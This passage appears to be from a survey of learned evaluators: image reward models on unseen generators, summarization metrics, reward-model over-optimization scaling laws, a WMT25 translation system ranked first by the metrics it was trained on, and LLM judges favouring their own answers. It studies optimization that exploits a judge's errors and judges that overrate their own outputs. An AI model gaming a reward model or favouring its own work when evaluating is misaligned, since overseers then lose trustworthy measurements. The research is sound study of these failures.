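HPSv2 lost 18 points on the newer images, but this can't mainly be a failure to generalize from its older training data. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, an older model that connects images with text, and a CLIP model trained on the newer data did no better. HPSv3 uses the same newer data with a much larger vision-language model, and that change of model brought most of the improvement.

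The old preference models still ranked whole generators fairly well, partly because the generators differed so much. HPSv3 gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 an average score of −0.24 and FLUX.1-dev 10.43. The old models were less reliable at finer distinctions. HPSv2 gave identical scores to three of the stronger generators, and PickScore had trouble with the mid-ranked ones.

*HPSv3++* (2026) tested HPSv3 on pairs of images in which both images came from Qwen-Image, a later model absent from HPSv3's training data. Annotators made separate judgments of aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt.

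| Version | HPDv3 | Qwen-Image, aesthetics | Qwen-Image, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 as released | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training on Qwen-Image pairs | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After further training with unlabelled images | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Training the model in the second row on about 191,000 labelled pairs produced the results in the third row, a gain of 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 for faithfulness. Compared with the released HPSv3, however, the gain for aesthetics almost disappears. The newer base model had slightly improved accuracy on familiar images but made it much worse on unfamiliar ones, and a test on HPDv3 alone would not have shown the drop.

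The released HPSv3 lost only two to four points on the new generator, but this was after the researchers had removed every pair on which HPSv3 and a second model both disagreed with the human annotators. This reduced the aesthetics pairs from 164,000 to 117,000 and the faithfulness pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If the test pairs are typical of the whole dataset, counting the removed pairs as errors lowers HPSv3's accuracy to about 0.745 × 117/164 = 53% for aesthetics and, by the same calculation, 48% for faithfulness, both close to chance. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, so its true accuracy is probably somewhere between these estimates and the published figures.

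Other studies suggest that the performance of image judges depends on the generator. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports that existing reward models tend to penalize features of high-quality images, which would put stronger generators at a disadvantage. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used several reward models to pick the best of many images from each of four generators. One reward model ranked first for all four, but the order of the others varied. A developer who chooses a reward model by its results on one generator may therefore choose badly for another.

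Some developers now keep collecting new votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

There is much less evidence on video. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares reward models for both images and video, but a controlled test on a held-out video generator seems to be missing. The outside benchmarks used for RoboJudge, the judge of robot videos, differed from its training data in more than the generator.

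### Summaries after GPT-3

Until 2022, most leading summarization systems were fine-tuned on large collections of news articles with reference summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared two such systems, BRIO and T0, with a version of GPT-3 that had only been told to summarize the article. Three people chose the best summary for each of 200 recent articles. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of CNN articles and 57% of BBC articles, compared with 36% and 30% for the runners-up.

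Automatic metrics often gave the older systems higher scores. ROUGE, an untrained formula similar to BLEU, scored GPT-3 about seven points below BRIO on the CNN test. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, which BRIO had been trained to imitate.

Two of the metrics, FactCC and DAE, were learned judges trained to detect factual errors, using reference summaries as examples of accurate summaries. DAE gave GPT-3 an average of 0.67 on CNN articles, below BRIO's 0.76, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. On XSum's BBC articles, DAE gave GPT-3 0.64 and BRIO only 0.30.

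The reversal seems to come from differences in style. Metrics tended to give lower scores to summaries that copied less of the article's wording. GPT-3 reworded CNN articles more than BRIO did, but it stayed much closer to the wording of BBC articles than the other two systems did. DAE may therefore have learned to treat copying as a sign of accuracy, much as reward models learn shortcuts from patterns in generators' outputs.

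The comparison is limited because people chose the summaries they preferred rather than rating accuracy, and because the metrics scored summaries of older articles than the ones people read. GPT-3 is also obsolete, so the result is weak evidence of how today's LLM judges handle today's summaries. It does show that a new way of building systems can reverse a metric's ranking.

### Shifted scores, broken rankings and the value of new labels

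Speech researchers test judges on unseen generators most regularly, because the VoiceMOS organizers plan for them. Image researchers more often introduce new generators together with new prompts and annotators, and HPSv3++ is unusual in testing a single unseen generator. In summarization, the arrival of GPT-3 created an unplanned test.

A constant shift leaves the ranking intact, so for speech it matters mainly when comparing a predicted MOS with listeners' ratings from another test. For image preference models, as for other reward models, a constant shift has no meaning. DAE's errors on summaries were more serious. Adding a fixed bonus to GPT-3's scores would have helped on CNN articles, but on BBC articles, where DAE already ranked GPT-3 first, it would only have exaggerated the lead.

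A few new labels can quickly improve a speech predictor. In the 2022 challenge, teams received only 136 rated clips from the Chinese test, about five per system, and the best system-level rank correlation was 0.979. The winning team also ran its own listening test to label more clips. But nearly all the systems in the final test had produced some of the 136 rated clips, so the result shows how well a predictor adapts to a new listening test, not how well it judges a system without any ratings.

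New labels help much less when listeners barely agree. Asonitis and colleagues fitted a combination of many predictors and audio features to at most a thousand pairs from each collection. The combination was right 52.3% of the time on the commercial voices, compared with 51.3% for the best single predictor. For images, the 191,000 pairs used to retrain HPSv3 clearly helped, but HPSv3++ doesn't show how much of the gain a few hundred pairs would have brought. Goyal and colleagues didn't retrain any of the summarization metrics.

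## What happens when a system has been trained to please the judge?

Training a system to raise a judge's score usually improves its outputs at first, but optimizing too far can undo that gain while the score keeps rising. At WMT25, a machine translation system trained this way came first in nearly every automatic ranking. Human raters placed it lower, though usually still among the better systems.

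### Why optimization selects a judge's errors

When a new system hasn't been trained to score well with the judge, the judge overrates some of its outputs and underrates others, so many of the errors cancel out. But training a system on the judge's scores favours the outputs that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This judge picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time, and its errors average zero across a system's responses. If the system then writes 100 responses to each prompt and submits only the highest-scoring one, that response scores about 3.5 points above the mean on average, but only half of that gain is quality and the other half is error. Neither the judge nor the kind of response has changed, so selection alone caused the overrating.

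Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If X is true quality and Z is the error, the real share of the gain is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

In this simple model, quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the judge must also get worse as optimization proceeds, which can happen when optimization pushes responses away from those in the judge's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. The judge gets worse in such cases because it fails to generalize to the unfamiliar outputs that optimization produces.

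### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimization with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

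They measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had moved from its starting point:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the optimized model's distribution of responses, π, differs from the original model's, π_init. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

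R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization counteracts the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Here is the best-of-n curve with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

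| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks when the response is chosen from about 147 candidates. Choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four, but the proxy's score for the chosen response is much higher. A developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop adding candidates.

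Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula also describes DPO and similar methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

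Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point, had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from that point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

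More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in quality in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of the limit by only about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score grew roughly as √log M.

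These experiments probably understate the problem, because a gold model stands in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their setup omits any gap between the labels and what people really want. Their gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that the gold model could not reveal. Gao and colleagues didn't expect 2022 language models to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

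### An accurate judge can be a poor trainer

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set often doesn't show how well it will hold up under optimization, so developers can't simply choose the most accurate one. They compared two kinds of generative reward model for creative writing: "answer-only" judges, trained by supervised fine-tuning to name the better of two stories, and "thinking" judges, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict.

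The ground truth was a gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Both kinds of judge were trained on its verdicts and then used to train language models through online DPO, in which a model keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices.

The thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the model trained by the answer-only judge higher. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Models trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

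A thinking judge also trained a better writer after 250 training steps than after 300, although its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between those points. A judge's size was a better guide to how good a writer it would train, at least for answer-only judges. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter writer's peak score from 1,488 to 1,719.

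These results and Malik and colleagues' findings on RLHF support choosing a reward model by the quality of the systems it trains. Raychev and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that answer-only judges train better systems. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference.

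The gold judge had also learned from stories written by people, but it was now rating text that language models had optimized to get high ratings from judges trained to imitate it. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated answer-only outputs began with the same line. A human reader might have rated these outputs lower.

### The translation system that topped the automatic ranking

Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, on scores from learned judges and entered it in WMT25, where people evaluated the translations. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with two main rewards: scores from the learned metric XCOMET-XXL, and scores from DeepSeek-V3 using prompts adapted from GEMBA, a standard method for judging translations with a language model. The team also rewarded correct terminology and penalized repetition,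 because models tended to repeat themselves late in training.

The organizers' automatic ranking combined five judges for most language pairs: XCOMET-XL (a smaller version of Tencent's reward metric), the learned metrics CometKiwi-XL and MetricX-24, and two language models with GEMBA prompts. Tencent had also used CometKiwi and GEMBA to filter its training data, so every judge except MetricX-24 was closely related to a metric used in training the system.

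Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human ratings. The table shows seven pairs in which the system's automatic rank was 1.0, the best possible. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranks include the human reference translation as a competitor. A range of ranks means that the ratings couldn't separate the system from its neighbours.

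| Language pair | Human score | Human rank | Best machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | Algharb, 88.4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 4–7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 |
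| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training signal may explain why the automatic and human rankings differ. They see similar shifts for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

The system was still strong, even though the automatic ranking was mistaken in placing it first. It was the best "constrained" system, meaning an open model with at most 20 billion parameters, in 10 language pairs. In eight of the 14 pairs that people rated on the 100-point scale, it came within four points of the best machine system, although some of its competitors were far larger.

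The result for Egyptian Arabic is the most dramatic but provides the least evidence about optimization. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which raters scored very low. Command R7B, a general language model that the organizers prompted without special tuning, scored only 3.7, so optimization isn't needed to explain a very low score. But optimizing for a metric that receives no label for the target language can't train a system to use the right dialect.

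Cohere's Command A gives a better idea of what optimization did, because it took part both in its original form and in a version tuned for the competition, CommandA-WMT. The tuned version also used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates several translations and picks the one most similar to the others, usually according to a metric. People rated both versions in seven language pairs, not counting English–Maasai, where every system did very badly. The tuned version had the better automatic rank in all seven and the better human score in five. Its human score was slightly lower than the original's in Czech–German, at 85.6 against 86.8, and much lower in Egyptian Arabic, at 34.6 against 74.0. Tuning usually improved the translations, but the automatic ranking did not reveal the two cases in which it made them worse.

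### Why a second judge gives limited protection

A natural safeguard is to train against one judge and check the result with another. This helps less when the two judges make the same errors.

In the earlier example, choosing the best of 100 responses raised the first judge's score by 3.5 points, half of which was error. If a second, equally accurate judge makes errors unrelated to the first's, it will measure an average gain of about 1.8 points, which is the true gain. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will measure about 3.2 points, which would appear to support nearly all of the inflated gain.

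Using both judges as the reward doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging two judges raises the share of the gain that is real from 50% to 67% if their errors are unrelated, but only to 53% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Jacob Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that scoring each response with an ensemble of several reward models reduces the exploitation of the models' errors but doesn't eliminate it.

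Learned translation metrics are likely to share errors because they learn from many of the same human ratings. The WMT25 organizers combined several judges partly to guard against systems tuned on one of them. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that scores from different learned metrics are often highly correlated, and that developers may have optimized their systems for LLM judges too.

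A different kind of judge can reveal that a metric has overrated a system. In English–Czech, a system called Laniqo chose its translations using automatic quality estimates and minimum Bayes risk decoding. XCOMET-XL ranked it second, but both LLM judges ranked it last among the machine systems that people rated, and the human raters put it close to last. A combined score would have partly hidden XCOMET-XL's error.

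The LLM judges were less helpful in Egyptian Arabic. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1. The LLM judges, whose prompt named the target language, put GPT-4.1 ahead, but only by 2 and 9 points, whereas human raters put it ahead by 74. The judge with the 9-point gap was GPT-4.1 itself, so self-preference may explain part of that gap.

A judge also loses its value as an independent check once developers optimize against it. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested judges on WMT25 translations into Chinese and Russian. The best learned metric reached a Kendall's τ of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, while the best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31. The team therefore used an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to pick its WMT26 entry from 16 candidate translations of each text. This may well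 have improved the translations, but high scores from that judge, or from one with similar preferences, are weaker evidence of their quality. For 2026, WMT decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics.

### What fresh labels can do

Over-optimization gets worse as a system's outputs move away from the responses in the judge's training data. Developers can counter this by pausing training, asking people to compare outputs from the current version, and updating the reward model with the results. If the system has learned to write overlong answers because the reward model overrates them, the new comparisons will include long answers that lose. The reward model can then learn to score such answers lower, which would have been hard to learn from the original data.

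Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of relabelling is therefore βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the quality gain from a single reward model peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72. Continuing to twice that distance with the same reward model reduces the gain to 0.83. Relabelling at the peak and using a new reward model for the second half would instead double the peak gain to 2.72.

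This is a calculation that Gao and colleagues did not test. They expect it to fail if the stages become too short. Relabelling also leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't prevent the kind of overrating in the best-of-100 example, where selection picks out random errors on familiar responses. Reducing those errors requires a more accurate reward model.

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved doesn't directly apply to relabelling, because their proof assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without any information about quality. In relabelling, the current system's outputs already reflect what earlier labels revealed about quality. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

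Judges need new ground truth as well as new outputs. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the judges always compared fresh stories from the current model but stayed fixed themselves. The model trained by a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge still fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501. By then, a model trained by a judge of the same kind that had not been fine-tuned had reached 542.

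## How strongly do language models favour their own answers?

Language models usually favour their own answers when they act as judges, but early studies overstated the effect. Those studies often counted a strong model's correct preference for its own better answer as bias, or mistook a weak model's guesses for favouritism. A comparison that corrects for both errors removes about 90% of the measured effect on average. The remainder is close to zero for many judges and large for a few. In a recent medical study, one judge ranked its own answers almost three places higher in a list of eight than the other judges did.

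### Why a high win rate proves little

Suppose model A writes the better answer to 70 of 100 questions and model B writes the better answer to the other 30. When each model judges all 100 pairs, A chooses its own answer 72 times and B chooses its own 45 times. A therefore chose its own answer only 2 more times than it wrote the better one, while B did so 15 more times. The simplest measure of self-preference, the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer, misses this difference and makes A look heavily biased towards itself and B slightly biased against itself.

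Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract the wins that a judge deserves. They start from the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the extra credit that the judge gives its own answer, then

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

DBG, the difference between the biased and gold judges, is the win rate that a judge gives itself minus the rate that an unbiased "gold" judge would give it. In practice, the gold verdict is the majority view of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

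The subtraction can reverse the conclusion. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, more than the 50.0% the Llama model awarded it but less than the gold panel's 54.5%. The comparison with Llama's verdicts suggests self-preference, but measured against the gold panel, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers.

DBG scores fell steeply as judge size increased, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Each test had 500 questions, so the smaller scores may be due to chance. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of the questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

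### Justified and harmful self-preference

Known answers make it possible to drop the gold panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They then looked only at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, and calculated two figures for each judge:

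Justified share = (own answer chosen and right) / (own answer chosen)

Harmful propensity = (own answer chosen and wrong) / (own answer wrong)

On the mathematics test, the justified share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and about 95% for the largest Llama model. On the other two tests, the share was between 81% and 89%. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on the mathematics test and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time (its harmful propensity).

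The two figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge wrote the right answer in 960 of 1,000 pairs and chose it every time. Its answer was wrong in the other 40 pairs, but it still chose that answer in 34 of them. Its justified share is 960/994, or 96.6%, and its harmful propensity is 34/40, or 85%. A judge that chose its own answer in all 1,000 pairs without reading either one would still have a justified share of 96%. A high justified share therefore shows that the judge is good at the task, but it is very little evidence that the judge is fair.

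Harmful propensity tended to rise with a model's ability, whereas DBG scores fell with size. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula that helps to explain the difference:

Bias = (1 − q)h − q(1 − m)

Here q is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers should win, h is the harmful propensity, and m is the share of deserved wins that the judge recognizes. The bias is the wins it awards itself wrongly minus the deserved wins it overlooks. These are two invented judges:

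| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons its answers should win (q) | 10% | 90% |
| Deserved wins it recognizes (m) | 50% | 95% |
| Deserved losses it turns into wins (h) | 50% | 80% |
| Wins it awards itself | 50% | 93.5% |
| Bias | +40 points | +3.5 points |

The strong judge more often picks its own answer when the other one is better, but its answers are rarely worse, so its overall bias is small. The weak judge picks at random and has no preference for its own answers, but it still gets a DBG score of 40 because random verdicts give a bad model far more wins than it deserves. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 41.7 is what a judge picking at random would get if its own answers deserved to win about 8% of the time.

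Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often a model judging such a pair chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include its answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so.

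The pairs may not have been as equal as the method requires. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult cases into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

### Do judges favour their own mistakes over other models' mistakes?

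A model that makes a mistake when answering a question may make the same mistake when judging answers to it. If it wrongly calculates that the answer is 12, it will probably accept 12 from any other model too. The harmful propensity measure counts this as self-preference, although the model doesn't favour the answer because it wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues add a control. For each question that judge J got wrong, they look for another model K that also got it wrong, and they have J compare each wrong answer with the same right answer from a third model, R. The effect of authorship is

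Δ = P(J chooses its own wrong answer over R's) − P(J chooses K's wrong answer over R's)

On the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 20-point difference could be due to self-preference. On tasks without known answers, such as translation, a panel of other models judged which answers were worse.

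The study reproduced four earlier experiments with 16 models on nine datasets. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Task | Judge | Preference for its own inferior answers | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 | −2.1 |
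| Factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Factual questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The reduction was about 99% for mathematics, 89% for programming, 83% for translation and 68% for truthfulness. In the first row, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose inferior answers about half the time whether or not they were its own, which supports the suspicion that it was guessing.

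Results vary widely around the average, with negative ones offsetting positive ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. More of the effect remained after the correction in larger judges. Across the nine published results for judges with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which cover mathematics, factual questions and programming, the average preference for their own wrong answers fell from 42 points to 10 after the correction. Some of these figures are based on few cases because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's result on mathematics comes from just 20 wrong answers.

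The control might also remove too much. If some of the comparison answers come from models in the judge's family, the control removes any preference for that family along with the judge's errors. Those errors also matter for ranking models, because a judge that accepts wrong answers from every model, without favouring its own, still overrates the models that make mistakes it can't detect.

The correction also casts doubt on one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and reasoning seemed to increase the bias of Qwen models.

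### Objective criteria don't remove the bias

Many recent benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that an answer should meet. This leaves less room for taste than asking which answer is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They calculated how often a judge passed criteria that an answer had in fact failed, and then took the ratio

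(rate for the judge's own answers) / (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

A fair judge should have a ratio of about 1. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly above it.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be large partly because GPT-5 is an accurate judge, right about 97% of all criteria on LiveCodeBench. A judge that makes few errors about other models' code can have a very high ratio even if it makes only a modest number of errors about its own. The tests that GPT-5's code failed are also likely to be hard for GPT-5 to judge. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the ratio of 20 does not include these adjustments.

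Judges favoured their own answers to a similar degree whether they applied a rubric or gave a single score, but significantly more when they compared two answers directly. Combining the verdicts of several judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

The results were more mixed on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations whose criteria include matters of judgment such as tone. The reference there was a majority vote of five models. Six judges were significantly more lenient towards their own answers than towards those of unrelated models, and four were significantly stricter. Self-preference shifted scores by as much as 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did.

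*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every multimodal judge tested, although the bias was relatively weak in GPT-4o.

### Eight judges rank medical answers

Most of these studies used models from 2024 or 2025. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

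The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares different judges' rankings of the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

On average, the judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The difference was positive for all eight judges.

Answer Score Bias is the same comparison using scores. The own-answer win rate is the share of rivals that a judge ranks below itself. The table's two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published win rates and rank biases.

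| Judge | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
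| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Different measures of self-preference give very different results. By win rate, Claude Opus 5 is the most biased judge, but the other judges also ranked its answers best on average. Qwen 3.5 122B seems not to favour itself because it ranked its own answers below those of most rivals, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of their rivals, which can happen when a judge gives everyone low scores. Because raw scores depend on how generously a judge scores in general, Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on ranks.

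When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, the bias still averaged 1.26 positions, so the scoring criteria didn't cause it. The bias appeared in all 30 medical specialties, ranging from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and chance could explain this variation. It was about the same size whether the authors' names were hidden or visible.

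The bias was only about half as large in 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played a doctor talking to a patient. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias averaged 0.89, compared with 2.94 on the single questions, so a judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

### Is the other judges' consensus a fair standard?

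Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their comparison with physicians' ratings, so a judge that ranks its own answer higher than the panel's consensus does may be right. On average, though, the eight judges ranked their own answers about 1.1 positions too high, whether or not the consensus is correct. The true ranks of the eight answers to a question must average 4.5, but the ranks that the judges gave their own answers average 3.4.

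This argument doesn't show which judges are at fault, and some of the overplacement may come from inaccuracy. Random errors pull an answer's average rank towards the middle of the list. If an answer belongs in last place, errors can only move it up, so an inaccurate Qwen judge would overrate its own weak answers even without favouring them.

The opposite problem arises at the top of the ranking. Suppose Claude Opus 5 always wrote the best answer and ranked it first. Any error by the other judges could only lower that answer. They placed it at 2.0 on average, so a perfectly accurate Opus judge would have a bias of +1.0. Its actual bias was +0.97. Comparing ranks for the same answer therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of quality, and in this case it can't distinguish self-preference from better judgment.

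Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of its own answers. The other judges ranked them 4.7 on average, near the middle of the list, where random errors would barely change the average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them 1.7. Either it strongly favours its own answers or the other seven judges share a weakness that makes them underrate those answers.

The judges on the panel may share blind spots. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the rankings, which may reflect useful detail or a shared bias toward long answers. If it is a bias, a judge without it would rank a concise model higher than the panel does. If that judge is the concise model itself, its better judgment would look like self-preference.

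Using a panel of judges can also make bias harder to detect. The "other" judges of each model's answers include a model from the same company, which may also favour them. On HealthBench, the reference sometimes included the judge's own vote, which Pombal and colleagues note makes self-preference look smaller than it is.

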